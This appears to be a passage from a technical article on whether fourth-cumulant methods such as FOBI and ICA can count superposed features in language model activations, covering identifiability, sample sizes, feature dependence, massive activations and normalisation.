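The error can be much larger. If each vector of Gaussian noise is multiplied by its own random positive number, the data contain no feature directions, but K has full rank. In two dimensions, K has the same form as in the colour plane, so fourth cumulants cannot distinguish the two cases. In 768 dimensions, the count would be 295,296. If the length of activation vectors varies from token to token for reasons unrelated to individual features, that variation would inflate the rank in the same way.

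The FOBI tests count only dimensions, so they allow signals to depend on one another. Without independence, the rank of K supports little more than a count of dimensions. Dependence among m features can produce at most m(m+1)/2 different matrices, so the rank implies only that m(m+1)/2 is at least as large. If K has full rank, then m ≥ p, the same lower bound that FOBI gives.

### What the data determine in principle

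For independent features, whether the data determine their directions depends on which statistics one uses and whether any feature is Gaussian.

The full set of fourth cumulants can determine more features than the rank of K suggests. *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2015) proves that a sum of m fourth-order terms, one per direction, has a unique decomposition for generic directions if m is below (p+1)(p+2)(p+3)/24, apart from one exception in four dimensions. For p = 768, that limit is about 19 million. But Kothari and colleagues note that computing the rank of a fourth-order array is NP-hard in general, and that efficient methods probably can't go far beyond p² terms even when the directions are random. Between 295,296 and 19 million features, the cumulants would determine the number of features, but there would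 be no practical way to compute it from them.

Wang and Seigal consider the full distribution of the data. They prove that if at most one source is Gaussian, generic mixing is identifiable for up to p(p−1)/2 sources, or 294,528 for p = 768. Beyond p(p−1)/2 + 1 sources, it isn't. (With exactly p(p−1)/2 + 1, the answer depends on p and sometimes on the particular directions.)

The limit comes from the Gaussian source. It has no cumulants above the second order, so its direction has to come from the covariance matrix, which is a weighted sum of all the $a_ja_j^{\top}$. The direction is ambiguous if some other vector b has a $bb^{\top}$ that is also a combination of these matrices. Wang and Seigal's example has three sources in a plane, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with the third one Gaussian. For b = (1, 2),

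$$bb^{\top}=-a_1a_1^{\top}+2a_2a_2^{\top}+2a_3a_3^{\top},$$

and they construct two sets of sources that produce identical data, one with its Gaussian source along (1, 1) and the other along (1, 2).

This limit is less restrictive for counting features than it sounds. According to a theorem that Wang and Seigal cite, the directions of the non-Gaussian sources are unique even when there are several Gaussian ones, as long as no two columns of the mixing matrix lie on the same line. So without Gaussian sources, as in the colour plane, there is no limit on the number of sources. These results use the full distribution, including cumulants of every order. Wang and Seigal also show that the second and fourth cumulants alone are enough for up to p(p−1)/2 sources, but only if the directions are generic and every non-Gaussian source has a nonzero fourth cumulant.

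### Ten sources in a plane

Xiao and colleagues analysed equally spaced sources. With ten such sources, 18 degrees apart, the full distribution determines the arrangement's rotation up to multiples of 18 degrees. But the fourth cumulants contain no information about this angle, because the excess kurtosis is 0.6 in every direction. No cumulant below order 20 changes when the arrangement rotates.

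The count is also wrong. K has eigenvalues 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so its rank is 3, although there are ten sources. Three equally spaced sources, each with an excess kurtosis of 1.2, would produce the same K as these ten, which each have an excess kurtosis of 4.

The remaining information is extremely faint. Even a task in which a random guess succeeds half the time requires at least about 60 million observations. Xiao and colleagues also construct an estimator, but they can guarantee the required accuracy only with about 15 billion observations. For large numbers of sources, their bounds imply that each additional source multiplies the required number of observations by roughly 5 to 11.

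This case is deliberately symmetrical. Xiao and colleagues show that even the covariance matrix can reveal the angle if the spacing is uneven in a known way. The case is also much more crowded than most estimates for language models would imply, with ten sources where the rank can be at most three. In p dimensions, K has full rank if the fourth cumulants are unchanged by every rotation, and independent features can produce that rank only if there are at least p(p+1)/2 of them. So in a 768-dimensional layer with fewer than 295,296 independent features of positive kurtosis, the fourth cumulants always contain some information about the directions. Whether anyone could extract it depends on the size of the sampling error relative to the eigenvalues of K.

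## How many activation samples would the estimates need?

The formulas for the eigenvalues of R and K assume unlimited data. The guarantees for the FOBI tests also hold only in the limit, as N grows and p stays fixed. Every noise eigenvalue then converges to p + 2, so with enough samples even a very weak signal can be distinguished from noise. But the simulations in *Asymptotic and bootstrap tests for the dimension of the non-Gaussian subspace* have only six or seven dimensions, whereas GPT-2 Small has 768 and larger models have thousands. The tests' usefulness on a real model depends on how far the noise eigenvalues are from p + 2 at a sample size that someone can collect. Numbers below without a named source are new calculations.

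### How far noise eigenvalues stray

The same paper derives the sampling error of R in the noise directions. For large N, each off-diagonal entry has a Gaussian error with variance v/N. Here v is the constant from the test's chi-squared formula, and it equals 2p + 8 when the data are entirely Gaussian. In that case, with p = 768 and a million samples, the typical error in one entry is about 0.04.

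However, R has 295,296 distinct entries, and their errors add up in the eigenvalues. By Wigner's semicircle law, a standard result about random matrices, independent errors of variance σ² in a large symmetric p × p matrix have eigenvalues that fill the range from −2σ√p to 2σ√p. Setting σ² = (2p + 8)/N gives a band for the sample eigenvalues of R:

$$p + 2 \;\pm\; 2\sqrt{\frac{p(2p+8)}{N}}.$$

This is a heuristic, because it combines a theorem for fixed p with a law for growing p. It gives the following half-widths:

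| Samples, N | p = 768 | p = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.9 | 36.7 |
| 1 million | 2.2 | 11.6 |
| 10 million | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 100 million | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The band's half-width is about 2.8p/√N, so a model with twice as many dimensions needs four times as many samples to keep the band the same width.

A signal direction can be lost inside this band. Another standard result about random matrices implies that a lone signal produces an eigenvalue outside the band only if its true shift exceeds a quarter of the band's width. With a million samples, that threshold is about 1.1 for p = 768 and 5.8 for p = 4,096. A feature that is on for one token in ten has an excess kurtosis of 5.1, so if the other directions were Gaussian, its eigenvalue would fall outside the band in the smaller model but not in the larger one.

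Heavy tails widen the noise band because they increase v. For example, in a 768-dimensional layer with 300 independent rare features and 468 dimensions of Gaussian noise, a million samples give a band with a half-width of about 7.5 if each feature is on for one token in 100, and about 24 if each is on for one in 1,000. The rare features are still easy to detect, with shifts of 95 and 995 respectively, but the wider band can hide more common features.

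With many more features than dimensions, every direction carries signal. In the equal-feature model, the shift is about p/L, and it exceeds the half-width of the band when

$$N > 4L(p + 2L).$$

With 50 features active at once, this comes to about 174,000 samples for p = 768 and 839,000 for p = 4,096. A million independent tokens should therefore be enough for the tests to return p, which is only a lower bound on the number of features. With 500 features active at once, p = 768 would need 3.5 million samples.

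Counting features by the rank of K needs far more data, because sampling error in K produces false eigenvalues of up to roughly 2.8p/√N, or 2.2 for p = 768 and a million samples. In the equal-feature model with 24,576 features, the true eigenvalues average 0.48, and the smallest is about 0.24. Reducing the false eigenvalues to 0.24 would take about 80 million independent samples. Projecting the activations to 300 dimensions first would save memory but raise the requirement to about 29 billion samples, because the smallest true eigenvalue would fall to 0.005.

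### Results for growing dimension

Mao and Wein (2021), in *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace*, study how to recover a single sparse direction hidden among Gaussian ones when p and N grow together. Their method is effectively FOBI, because it computes a matrix equal to (R − (p + 2)I)/N and takes the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is furthest from zero. For a Bernoulli-Gaussian source that is on for a fraction a of samples, they prove that this works if pa is much smaller than √N and p is much smaller than N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

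The band heuristic gives nearly the same condition. The source's excess kurtosis is about 3/a, which exceeds half the band's half-width when pa is below roughly 2√N. Mao and Wein also prove that when pa is much larger than √N, no algorithm in a broad efficient class can even detect the source. If the feature is active on one token in 100 and there are a million samples, pa is 7.7 at p = 768 and 41 at p = 4,096, far below √N = 1,000. FOBI should therefore easily find a lone rare feature in Gaussian noise, and a better efficient algorithm could improve on it only slightly in this setting.

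Auddy and Yuan consider p independent sources in p dimensions, with kurtoses between fixed limits. Any method needs a sample size of order p/ε² to estimate every source direction with an error of ε, measured as the sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions. They construct an estimator that needs only this many samples, but it must examine a number of directions that grows exponentially with p. Their lower bound for efficient algorithms is of order p² samples, up to logarithmic factors, and they give a practical method that achieves it.

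FastICA with its usual random start can do much worse. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) hide one source in otherwise Gaussian data. The source takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, and Gaussian noise blurs it. FastICA found the hidden direction within a few steps when given p⁴ samples, but with p² samples its estimate stayed about as close to that direction as a random guess. They prove that a single step from a random start makes no real progress below p³ samples and succeeds at order p⁴. Stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, needs about p³ samples for the same task, or about p² with a suitably smoothed objective.

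The following sample sizes leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are only orders of magnitude:

| Task | Growth | p = 768 | p = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p sources, any method, error 0.1 | p/ε² | 77,000 | 410,000 |
| p sources, efficient methods | p² | 590,000 | 17 million |
| One hidden source, ordinary gradient descent | p³ | 450 million | 69 billion |
| One hidden source, FastICA | p⁴ | 350 billion | 280 trillion |

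### Why FastICA can still converge on a million tokens

Liu and Han fitted FastICA to a million activation vectors per layer, and most of the GPT-2 Small fits converged. This doesn't contradict the p⁴ result, which concerns finding one weak source from a random start. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of 0.036 with any given source, but about 0.12 with the nearest of 768 independent sources.

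Each step of kurtosis-based FastICA turns a source's weight w into κw³, where κ is the source's excess kurtosis. With a million samples, sampling error also adds a random vector of length about 0.11. For a lone ±1 source, κw³ is at most 0.0001 in size, far smaller than the error. For a source that starts with a weight of 0.12, κw³ would exceed the error at the first step if κ were above about 60. Liu and Han list GPT-2 components with excess kurtosis from 23 to 298, but they used a different measure of non-Gaussianity in the search, so the comparison is only rough.

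Ricci and colleagues found a similar gap between theory and practice with photographs. On small patches of ImageNet images, FastICA made no clear progress with 2p samples but found a non-Gaussian direction with 2p², far fewer than p⁴. They suggest that the strong non-Gaussianity of real images makes up for the algorithm's inefficiency. A million tokens in 768 dimensions is 1.7p² samples, so strong non-Gaussianity might also help FastICA on language model activations.

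However, convergence alone is weak evidence that there is enough data, because it means only that the estimated directions have stopped changing. Liu and Han scaled every activation vector to the same length and applied the strictest convergence criterion. The estimates converged in 8 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers with a million vectors, and in 9 layers with 1,000. A thousand samples in 768 dimensions are far too few to estimate the sources reliably, so some of those fits probably reflect chance patterns in the sample.

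### Non-Gaussian directions in Gaussian data

Such an accident is easy to construct in purely Gaussian data by choosing the direction that points straight at one of the samples. That sample's projection is about √p, while the projections of the others look like ordinary Gaussian draws. The fourth power of √p is p², so this one sample raises the measured excess kurtosis by about p²/N. With a million samples, the false kurtosis is 0.6 at p = 768 and 16.8 at p = 4,096, and a search over all directions could find higher values.

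This helps explain why p² keeps appearing as a threshold. If N is far below p², a direction that points at one sample can have higher sample kurtosis than any real source. Auddy and Yuan prove that in this case, the direction with the highest sample kurtosis is nearly perpendicular to every source, so a better search algorithm wouldn't help. Very rare features are less vulnerable to this problem because their own kurtosis is so high. Särelä and Vigário (2003) warn in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* that ICA produces spike-like signals when there are too few samples or too much noise.

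With even less data, a search can find a projection with almost any shape. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, study structureless Gaussian data as the number of dimensions p and the number of samples N both grow. If p/N tends to infinity, then for any given distribution, some projection of the data approximates it. If the ratio tends to a positive constant, some non-Gaussian shapes are still possible, and if it tends to zero, every projection looks Gaussian. The ratio was 0.77 in the fits with 1,000 vectors and below 0.001 with a million. The lower ratio is less reassuring for kurtosis than for the overall shape, because one extreme sample can change the kurtosis without changing the rest of the distribution.

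Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, analyse searches for the direction with the lowest kurtosis. They prove that if the number of samples N is even and the data contain at least N − 1 dimensions of pure noise, some noise direction has a sample excess kurtosis of exactly −2, the lowest possible value. False minima appear with well under N − 1 noise dimensions and get deeper as the search covers more dimensions.

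A false direction's kurtosis drops to about zero when measured again on fresh samples. Checking for this drop would be useful for activations and take little compute. But as Grozavescu and Girolami point out, it doesn't fix the search, since rejecting a false direction doesn't reveal the true one. Searching fewer dimensions does help if one already knows which dimensions contain the signal, but when the goal is to count features, identifying those dimensions is part of the purpose of the tests.

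### Tokens from the same document

All of these sample sizes assume independent samples. Liu and Han drew their million token positions from the 10,000 documents in Pile-10k, cutting each document off at 1,024 tokens, for an average of about 100 positions per document. Tokens in one document share a topic, a language and a style, and some of the components stayed active over several words. One financial component responded to "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash" in the same sentence.

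The loss is greatest for features that apply to whole documents. If one document in 1,000 is in French, a sample of this kind has about 1,000 French tokens from only about 10 documents. The estimated frequency of French then has a typical error of about 32%, instead of the 3% that 1,000 independent French tokens would give.

Gaussian noise is more forgiving. If two samples have a correlation of r in every noise direction, their contributions to the sampling error of R have a correlation of only r⁴, because that error depends on fourth-order products. With 100 samples per document, the effective sample size is N/(1 + 99r⁴). For a million tokens this gives:

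| Correlation within a document, r | Effective samples | Half-width, p = 768 | Half-width, p = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 11.6 |
| 0.3 | 555,000 | 2.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 | 139,000 | 5.8 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 24,000 | 14 | 75 |

Real correlations presumably weaken with distance, so using a single value of r is a simplification. Moderate correlation does little harm, but strong correlation could make the tests overcount badly, as Zhao and colleagues found with smooth noise in simulated brain scans. Taking only one or two tokens from each document would largely avoid the problem, and there is enough text to make this practical. It takes more computation, because the model has to process the preceding text for every token sampled.

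### The cost of the bootstrap

The asymptotic test is cheap in any dimension. One pass through the data gives R, and its eigenvalues are enough to compute the test statistic for every k. The bootstrap is much more expensive because it builds new data sets for each k and runs FOBI on all of them. Each run takes roughly 4Np² multiplications. The table assumes a million samples, 200 artificial data sets per hypothesis and a processor that performs ten trillion multiplications per second:

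| | p = 768 | p = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis | 47 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Every k from 0 to p − 1 | 10 hours | 64 days |
| Binary search | 8 minutes (10 tests) | 4.5 hours (12 tests) |

Zhao and colleagues used binary search for this reason, though they ran their own resampling test on only six of the 342 children because it required so much computing. They caution that an estimate built from several tests may be problematic in high dimensions. The usual corrections for multiple testing could also weaken the tests, because the hypotheses are nested. For example, if there are at most 100 signals, there are also at most 200.

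Binary search doesn't make the bootstrap valid for correlated tokens. Drawing whole documents instead of single tokens would preserve the dependence in the signal part. But the artificial noise would also need realistic correlations within each document, estimated beforehand from the activations.

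## Do model activations satisfy the assumptions?

The formulas so far assume that features are statistically independent, that each has one direction, and that any added noise is Gaussian. Trained language models probably violate all three assumptions. Some violations only stop FOBI from separating the features, while others also change the estimated number of features. The calculations below are new unless a source is named, and they assume unlimited data unless a sample size is given.

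### Features that occur together

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, assumes that features in real networks are rarely independent, because concepts that appear together in the data tend to be active together. The benchmark builds this dependence into its artificial data and doesn't measure it in real networks, but the assumption is hard to doubt.

Suppose that one token in 20 is French, one in 100 mentions Paris, and half of the Paris tokens are French. The two features then have a correlation of 0.21. Whitening removes correlations from the data by pushing the two feature directions apart. If nothing else occupies the two dimensions they span, the directions are about 102 degrees apart in whitened space. FOBI's eigenvectors are always perpendicular, so at least one of them is 6 degrees or more from its feature's direction. JADE and FastICA have the same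 problem, since they also estimate perpendicular directions in whitened data. The count is still 2, because the tests allow signals to depend on one another.

Hierarchies are a more extreme kind of co-occurrence. *SynthSAEBench* gives the example of golden retrievers, which are dogs, which are animals. If "dog" and "golden retriever" are on/off features with directions $a_1$ and $a_2$, the activation is 0 when neither is on, $a_1$ for a poodle and $a_1 + a_2$ for a golden retriever. Two mutually exclusive features, "other dog" along $a_1$ and "golden retriever" along $a_1 + a_2$, would produce the same three points with the same frequencies, so no method that uses only the activations could tell the two descriptions apart. Both give a count of 2, but the features they count are different.

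### Features that exclude one another

Huang and Hahn (2025) argue in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* that mutual exclusion between features is pervasive in language models. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token, and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob. They expect a model to superpose features from the same mutually exclusive group and to keep features from different groups perpendicular.

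A small network was trained to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The network gave each group its own five-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces were perpendicular. FOBI's count for this network could therefore be at most 10, although there are 40 features and only two independent variables, one per group.

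The evidence from real models is less direct. Huang and Hahn divided GPT-2 Small's activation space into subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible. They replaced one subspace at a time with its value from a different input to test whether a known piece of information, such as the previous token, was concentrated in one subspace. The concentration score averaged 0.71 for their subspaces, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for random subspaces. This suggests that GPT-2 encodes some variables in separate subspaces, but it doesn't show that the features within each subspace are mutually exclusive.

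*Invariant Coordinate Selection and Fisher discriminant subspace* (Becquart, Archimbaud and colleagues, 2024) analyses how mutually exclusive groups affect FOBI's eigenvalues. Suppose every token is in exactly one of k states, and each state has one fixed activation vector. After centring, these k vectors span at most k − 1 dimensions. If they span all k − 1, the eigenvalues depend only on how common each state is.

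When two states are equally common, there is a simple formula. A state that holds on a fraction a of tokens has a squared length of 1/a − 1 after whitening. The other p − (k − 1) dimensions, if they are independent of the state, add p − (k − 1) to the squared length on average. In the direction that separates the two states, every other state has the value zero, so the eigenvalue is

$$p + \frac{1}{a} - k.$$

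If a researcher samples only the names of the seven days of the week, all equally common, then k = 7 and a = 1/7. The seven features span six dimensions, and each eigenvalue is p, which is 2 below the Gaussian value. In ordinary text most tokens aren't day names, so "no day name" is an eighth state and the features span seven dimensions. If each day name accounts for one token in 1,000, six of the eigenvalues are p + 992, compared with p + 997 for each of seven independent features of the same rarity. Exclusion therefore has little effect on rare features, as long as the whole group is usually off. It removes most of the contrast with the Gaussian value only when some member of the group is always on, as in the earlier example of 100 topics.

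The formula also gives a blind spot at a = 1/(k + 2), where the eigenvalue equals the Gaussian value, p + 2. With three states that hold on 60%, 20% and 20% of tokens, for example, one of the two signal dimensions has the same eigenvalue as Gaussian noise. Becquart and colleagues found this case numerically. They also found that an eigenvalue crosses the Gaussian value when a state's share is about 14% with five states and 8% with ten, which agrees with 1/(k + 2). The blind spot, which is at 21% for a single on/off feature, therefore moves to lower frequencies as the number of states grows.

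### A weaker condition than independence

In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) conclude that when there are as many sources as dimensions, a separation method can tolerate dependence between sources as long as they are *pairwise mean independent*. This means that knowing the value of one source must not change the expected value of any other, though it may change how widely the other varies. For example, two sources that both become larger in magnitude on some tokens, but remain equally likely to be positive or negative, satisfy the condition.

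They prove that the data determine the sources under this condition, apart from special cases. They also prove that the data generally don't determine the sources if even one source's expected value depends on another source. A method that uses only fourth cumulants requires the sources to all have different fourth cumulants, as FOBI does.

FOBI itself needs a slightly stronger condition. Its matrix is diagonal for the true sources if each source's expected value stays the same given all the other sources together. It isn't enough for the expected value to stay the same given each of the others separately. For instance, the size of a third source could depend on whether the first two have the same sign. Every pair would satisfy the condition, but the FOBI matrix would have a nonzero entry linking the first two sources.

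The result helps little with on/off features. The expected value of an on/off feature is the probability that it is on, so if that probability doesn't change with the other feature's value, the two features are independent. Mutually exclusive features, hierarchies, and the French and Paris example all fail the condition. The condition is more useful for features that take positive and negative values equally often, but SAE directions usually have only positive activations.

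Ribot and colleagues also tested a separation algorithm. With two dependent sources and a million samples, it found the correct directions at every level of dependence, whereas FastICA and JADE succeeded only when the sources were close to independent. On brain recordings reduced to five dimensions, the team measured the ratio of the fourth cumulants that each condition requires to be zero to all the fourth cumulants. The lowest ratio under independence was 0.54, compared with 0.09 under the weaker condition. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the weaker condition requires fewer cumulants to be zero.

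The algorithm is far from usable on a language model. It has to be run from many random starting rotations, and the number of starts it needed grew roughly tenfold with each extra dimension. At five dimensions, 25 starts were too few. Ribot and colleagues leave the case with more sources than dimensions as an open problem.

### Circles, curves and regions

The additive model gives every feature a single direction. In the best-known counterexample, a model places the seven days of the week in order on a circle, and months can form a similar circle. A circle occupies two dimensions however many points lie on it, so FOBI counts 2 for the days and 2 for the months. The following table compares this with the case where each day has its own direction. It assumes that tokens without a day of the week lie at the centre of the circle. If they don't, the difference between those tokens and the days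 can add a third dimension.

| How the model stores the day | Sampled tokens | Count | Eigenvalues relative to p + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven directions | Weekday names only | 6 | −2 |
| Seven directions | All text, each day on one token in 1,000 | 7 | +990 (six), +983 (one) |
| Circle | Weekday names only | 2 | −2 |
| Circle | All text, each day on one token in 1,000 | 2 | +282 |

The same seven concepts can therefore count as 2, 6 or 7. The shifts of −2 would also be hard to detect in a large model. With a million samples and p = 4,096, sampling error hides a lone signal whose shift is smaller than about 5.8.

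Curves can instead raise the count. Suppose a model stores an angle θ as cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ and sin 3θ, in six perpendicular directions. The activations then lie on a closed curve that spans six dimensions, although θ alone determines the position on it. If all angles are equally common, FOBI returns 6.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) describe activations by regions instead of directions, using a mixture of Gaussian clouds, each with its own centre and ten main directions of variation. They fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clouds to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some clouds were narrow, such as one for the token "National", and others covered a broad theme such as films. Moving an activation towards a cloud's centre steered the model's output better than SAE features did in most of their tests. This makes regions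 a useful description, but it doesn't rule out underlying linear features. As with an SAE, the researchers choose the number of clouds.

If activations were such a mixture, there would be little Gaussian noise for the tests to find. The clouds that Shafran and colleagues fitted have different shapes, whereas *Asymptotic and bootstrap tests for the dimension of the non-Gaussian subspace* covers mixtures whose clouds all have the same shape, so that only the dimensions that separate the centres count as signal. When the shapes differ, a direction in which every cloud has the same centre is still non-Gaussian if some clouds are wider along it than others. For example, if the variance is 0.5 in half of the clouds and 1.5 in the other, equally common half, the excess kurtosis is 0.75. Even 1,000 clouds with ten main directions each would have 10,000 directions in total, more than twice the 4,096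 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. The tests would therefore probably count all p dimensions as non-Gaussian, however many clouds there are.

### The part that features don't explain

The tests also assume that the remainder is Gaussian and independent of the signal, but the additive model doesn't require this. Shi and colleagues' survey of superposition describes the remainder as unmodelled structure or noise. It lists "dark matter", the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct, among the known problems of these methods.

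The three SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet give some indirect evidence that this part has structure. The largest had over ten times as many live directions as the smallest. Some of the extra directions probably split features that the smallest SAE already had, but others represented rarer concepts that it had missed, which must therefore have been in its remainder.

It would be correct for the tests to count such concepts as signal, but given enough samples they also count any other departure from a Gaussian, however slight. With p = 768 and ten million independent samples, a single non-Gaussian direction can be detected if its excess kurtosis exceeds about 0.35. A Student's t distribution with 21 degrees of freedom has that much, and its histogram looks almost exactly Gaussian. With 100 million samples, an excess kurtosis of 0.1 is enough. If no direction in a network is perfectly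 Gaussian, the count will keep rising with the sample size until it reaches p.

### Massive activations

FOBI weights each token by the squared length of its activation vector, so unusually long vectors strongly affect the result. Language models produce some extremely long ones. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies massive activations, in which a few tokens have values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector suddenly becomes much longer at layer 7. Later layers preserve this long vector because each layer adds its output to what it receives. The vector's direction is nearly the same for every input.

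*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports massive activations in LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models. They also seem hard to remove by changing the architecture. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for their answer. The first token's massive activation reappeared in that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the activation stronger.

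Whitening limits how much massive tokens can distort the eigenvalues. If a fraction ε of tokens share one very distant point, their squared length after whitening is about 1/ε, so their effect depends on how rare they are, not on how far away the point was. A single massive token in a sample of a million produces an eigenvalue of about one million. With p = 768, that is more than the other 767 eigenvalues combined. If one token in 1,000 is massive, the eigenvalue is at most in the thousands.

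The other eigenvalues can change too. Suppose a million samples contain ten massive tokens, each with a squared length of about 100,000, which otherwise vary as much as ordinary ones. Each token is weighted by its squared length, which also magnifies its chance variation in the noise directions. This produces nine false signals, with eigenvalues roughly 60 to 90 above the Gaussian value.

A different problem arises if every document begins with the same special token. A language model that reads from left to right computes exactly the same vector for this token every time, because there is no earlier text to influence it. These tokens don't vary at all in the noise directions, and the Gaussian eigenvalue changes from p + 2 to about

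$$\frac{p+1}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With p = 768, this is 769.8 instead of 770 if the start token makes up one token in 1,000, and 776.8 if it makes up one in 100. With enough data, the tests would reject every dimension below 768. Leaving start tokens out of the sample solves this problem.

### A scale shared by all directions

Removing the most extreme vectors still leaves ordinary variation in length. Suppose that the activations contain no features at all. Each whitened vector is y = cg, where g is standard Gaussian noise in p dimensions and c is a random positive number, independent of g, with $\mathbb{E}[c^2] = 1$. Then

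$$R = \mathbb{E}\big[c^4\,\|g\|^2\,gg^{\top}\big] = \mathbb{E}[c^4]\,(p+2)\,I = \big(1+\mathrm{Var}(c^2)\big)(p+2)\,I.$$

Every eigenvalue rises by the same amount, (p + 2)Var(c²), and the tests return p. This happens even when c² varies very little. If c² has a standard deviation of 0.1, the eigenvalues rise by 7.7 for p = 768 and by 41 for p = 4,096, and a million independent samples are enough to detect either rise.

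Gaussian noise multiplied by a random factor c can produce the same eigenvalues as evenly spread superposition. In a 768-dimensional layer with 24,576 equally rare features and 50 active at once, every eigenvalue is about 15 above the Gaussian value. The scaled noise gives the same shift if c² has a standard deviation of 0.14. We therefore can't use the eigenvalues to tell whether a layer has tens of thousands of features or none.

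A common scale does less harm when there are fewer features than dimensions. If independent sources all share the scale c, the eigenvectors of R still point at the sources, and the eigenvalues become

$$\mathbb{E}[c^4]\,(p+2+\kappa_i).$$

For example, suppose a 768-dimensional layer has 300 features, each on for one token in 100, and 468 dimensions of Gaussian noise. If Var(c²) is 0.02, the noise eigenvalues rise from 770 to about 785 and the feature eigenvalues from 865 to about 882. The two groups are still clearly separate, but the standard test returns 768 because no eigenvalue equals 770.

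*Asymptotic and bootstrap tests for the dimension of the non-Gaussian subspace* suggests an alternative test based only on the variance of the supposed noise eigenvalues. It would avoid this error and correctly return 300 here, because a common scale moves those eigenvalues together and barely changes their variance. However, it would return 0 in the evenly spread superposition model.

### Vectors of constant length

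The opposite extreme is a layer in which every whitened vector has the same length. Since the average squared length is always p, each one must equal p, and

$$R = \mathbb{E}\big[\|y\|^2\,yy^{\top}\big] = p\,\mathbb{E}\big[yy^{\top}\big] = p\,I.$$

This holds whatever the features are. For example, p independent coin flips, each scored +1 or −1, always form a vector with squared length p. Points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere also all have the same length, but their distribution has no special directions. FOBI produces the same matrix for both. All its eigenvalues are 2 below the Gaussian value, so with enough data the tests return p in both cases, and the eigenvectors are arbitrary.

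### What normalisation changes

Many language models fix the length of activation vectors before passing them to the next computation. As Shi, Wang and colleagues explain, RMSNorm divides each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Before the weights are applied, all the vectors have the same length. Layer normalisation, an older variant that GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the average of the coordinates. This removes one dimension, so the count can be at most p − 1 before the learned weights and offsets are applied. Liu and Han similarly divided each activation vector by its length before running ICA, which made the algorithm more stable.

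Neither procedure produces the constant-length case, because centring and whitening come afterwards and change the lengths. For example, activations in a plane might take four values of length 1: (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with probability 45%, and (0, 1) and (0, −1), each with probability 5%. The variances along the two axes are 0.9 and 0.1, so whitening gives the common points a squared length of 1.11 and the rare ones a squared length of 10. These are also the eigenvalues of R, and because they differ, FOBI can still distinguish the two axes.

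Normalisation helps by removing a common scale, since dividing cg by its length cancels c. It also weakens massive activations. Suppose one token in 1,000 points entirely along the massive direction after normalisation, while the other tokens have a standard deviation of 0.1 along it. The excess kurtosis in that direction is then about 8, compared with nearly 1,000 if the massive vectors keep their original length.

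However, normalisation can also create a common scale where there was none. Liu and Han describe raw activations as highly anisotropic, meaning that their variance is very unequal across directions. Suppose that the activations are purely Gaussian and that d directions, all with equal variance, contain almost all of it. These directions determine the length of each vector. Dividing by the length then multiplies the p − d quiet directions by a shared random number. After whitening, the eigenvalue in each quiet direction is

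$$(p-d+2)\,\frac{d-2}{d-4} + d.$$

For p = 768 and d = 100, this is 784, or 14 above the Gaussian value. For d = 50, the shift is 31. The shift at d = 100 is close to the shift of about 15 that 50 active features would cause, even though the data contain no features. Whitening before normalising would be worse, because it produces exactly the constant-length case. A researcher who normalises activations should therefore run the same procedure on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the raw activations, and use the resulting eigenvalues as the baseline instead of p + 2.

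### Robust scatter matrices

Another option is to replace FOBI's two matrices with robust ones, such as the Cauchy-type and Huber-type pair from *Non-Gaussian component analysis*. The Cauchy-type estimator gives a vector of length r, measured after standardising with the estimator itself, the weight

$$\frac{p+1}{r^2+1}.$$

A vector with ten times the typical squared length then contributes about as much as a typical vector, whereas in FOBI it contributes 100 times as much. This should keep a few tokens with massive activations from dominating the result.

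Robust matrices also work better than FOBI when the data are non-Gaussian only because of a common random scale. Gaussian noise with a random scale has an elliptical distribution, for which all scatter matrices are proportional to one another. The eigenvalues for any pair of matrices are therefore equal. The general test uses only differences between eigenvalues, so it correctly finds no signal.

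The same property makes the test miss superposition when the features are evenly arranged. With three equally rare colours in the colour plane, rotating the data by 120 degrees leaves its distribution unchanged. Every scatter matrix must then have the same scatter in all directions in the plane, so the test returns 0 instead of 2.

To separate on/off features, which are far from symmetric, most of the robust matrices also need the pairwise differences that Heinonen and Virta use. These differences increase the influence of outliers, because each outlier appears in many pairs. In the simulations in *Non-Gaussian component analysis*, the pairwise versions were less robust than the originals. Using all pairs also took too much computation at 4,000 samples, even in six dimensions. A faster version that used each sample in 100 differences needed more data to work well. For a million activation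 vectors, it would still involve tens of millions of differences.

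## What has independent component analysis found in language models?

Researchers have run FastICA on word embeddings and on language model activations, and their results give some idea of what FOBI would find there. The calculations below are new unless a source is named.

### Word embeddings and an early baseline

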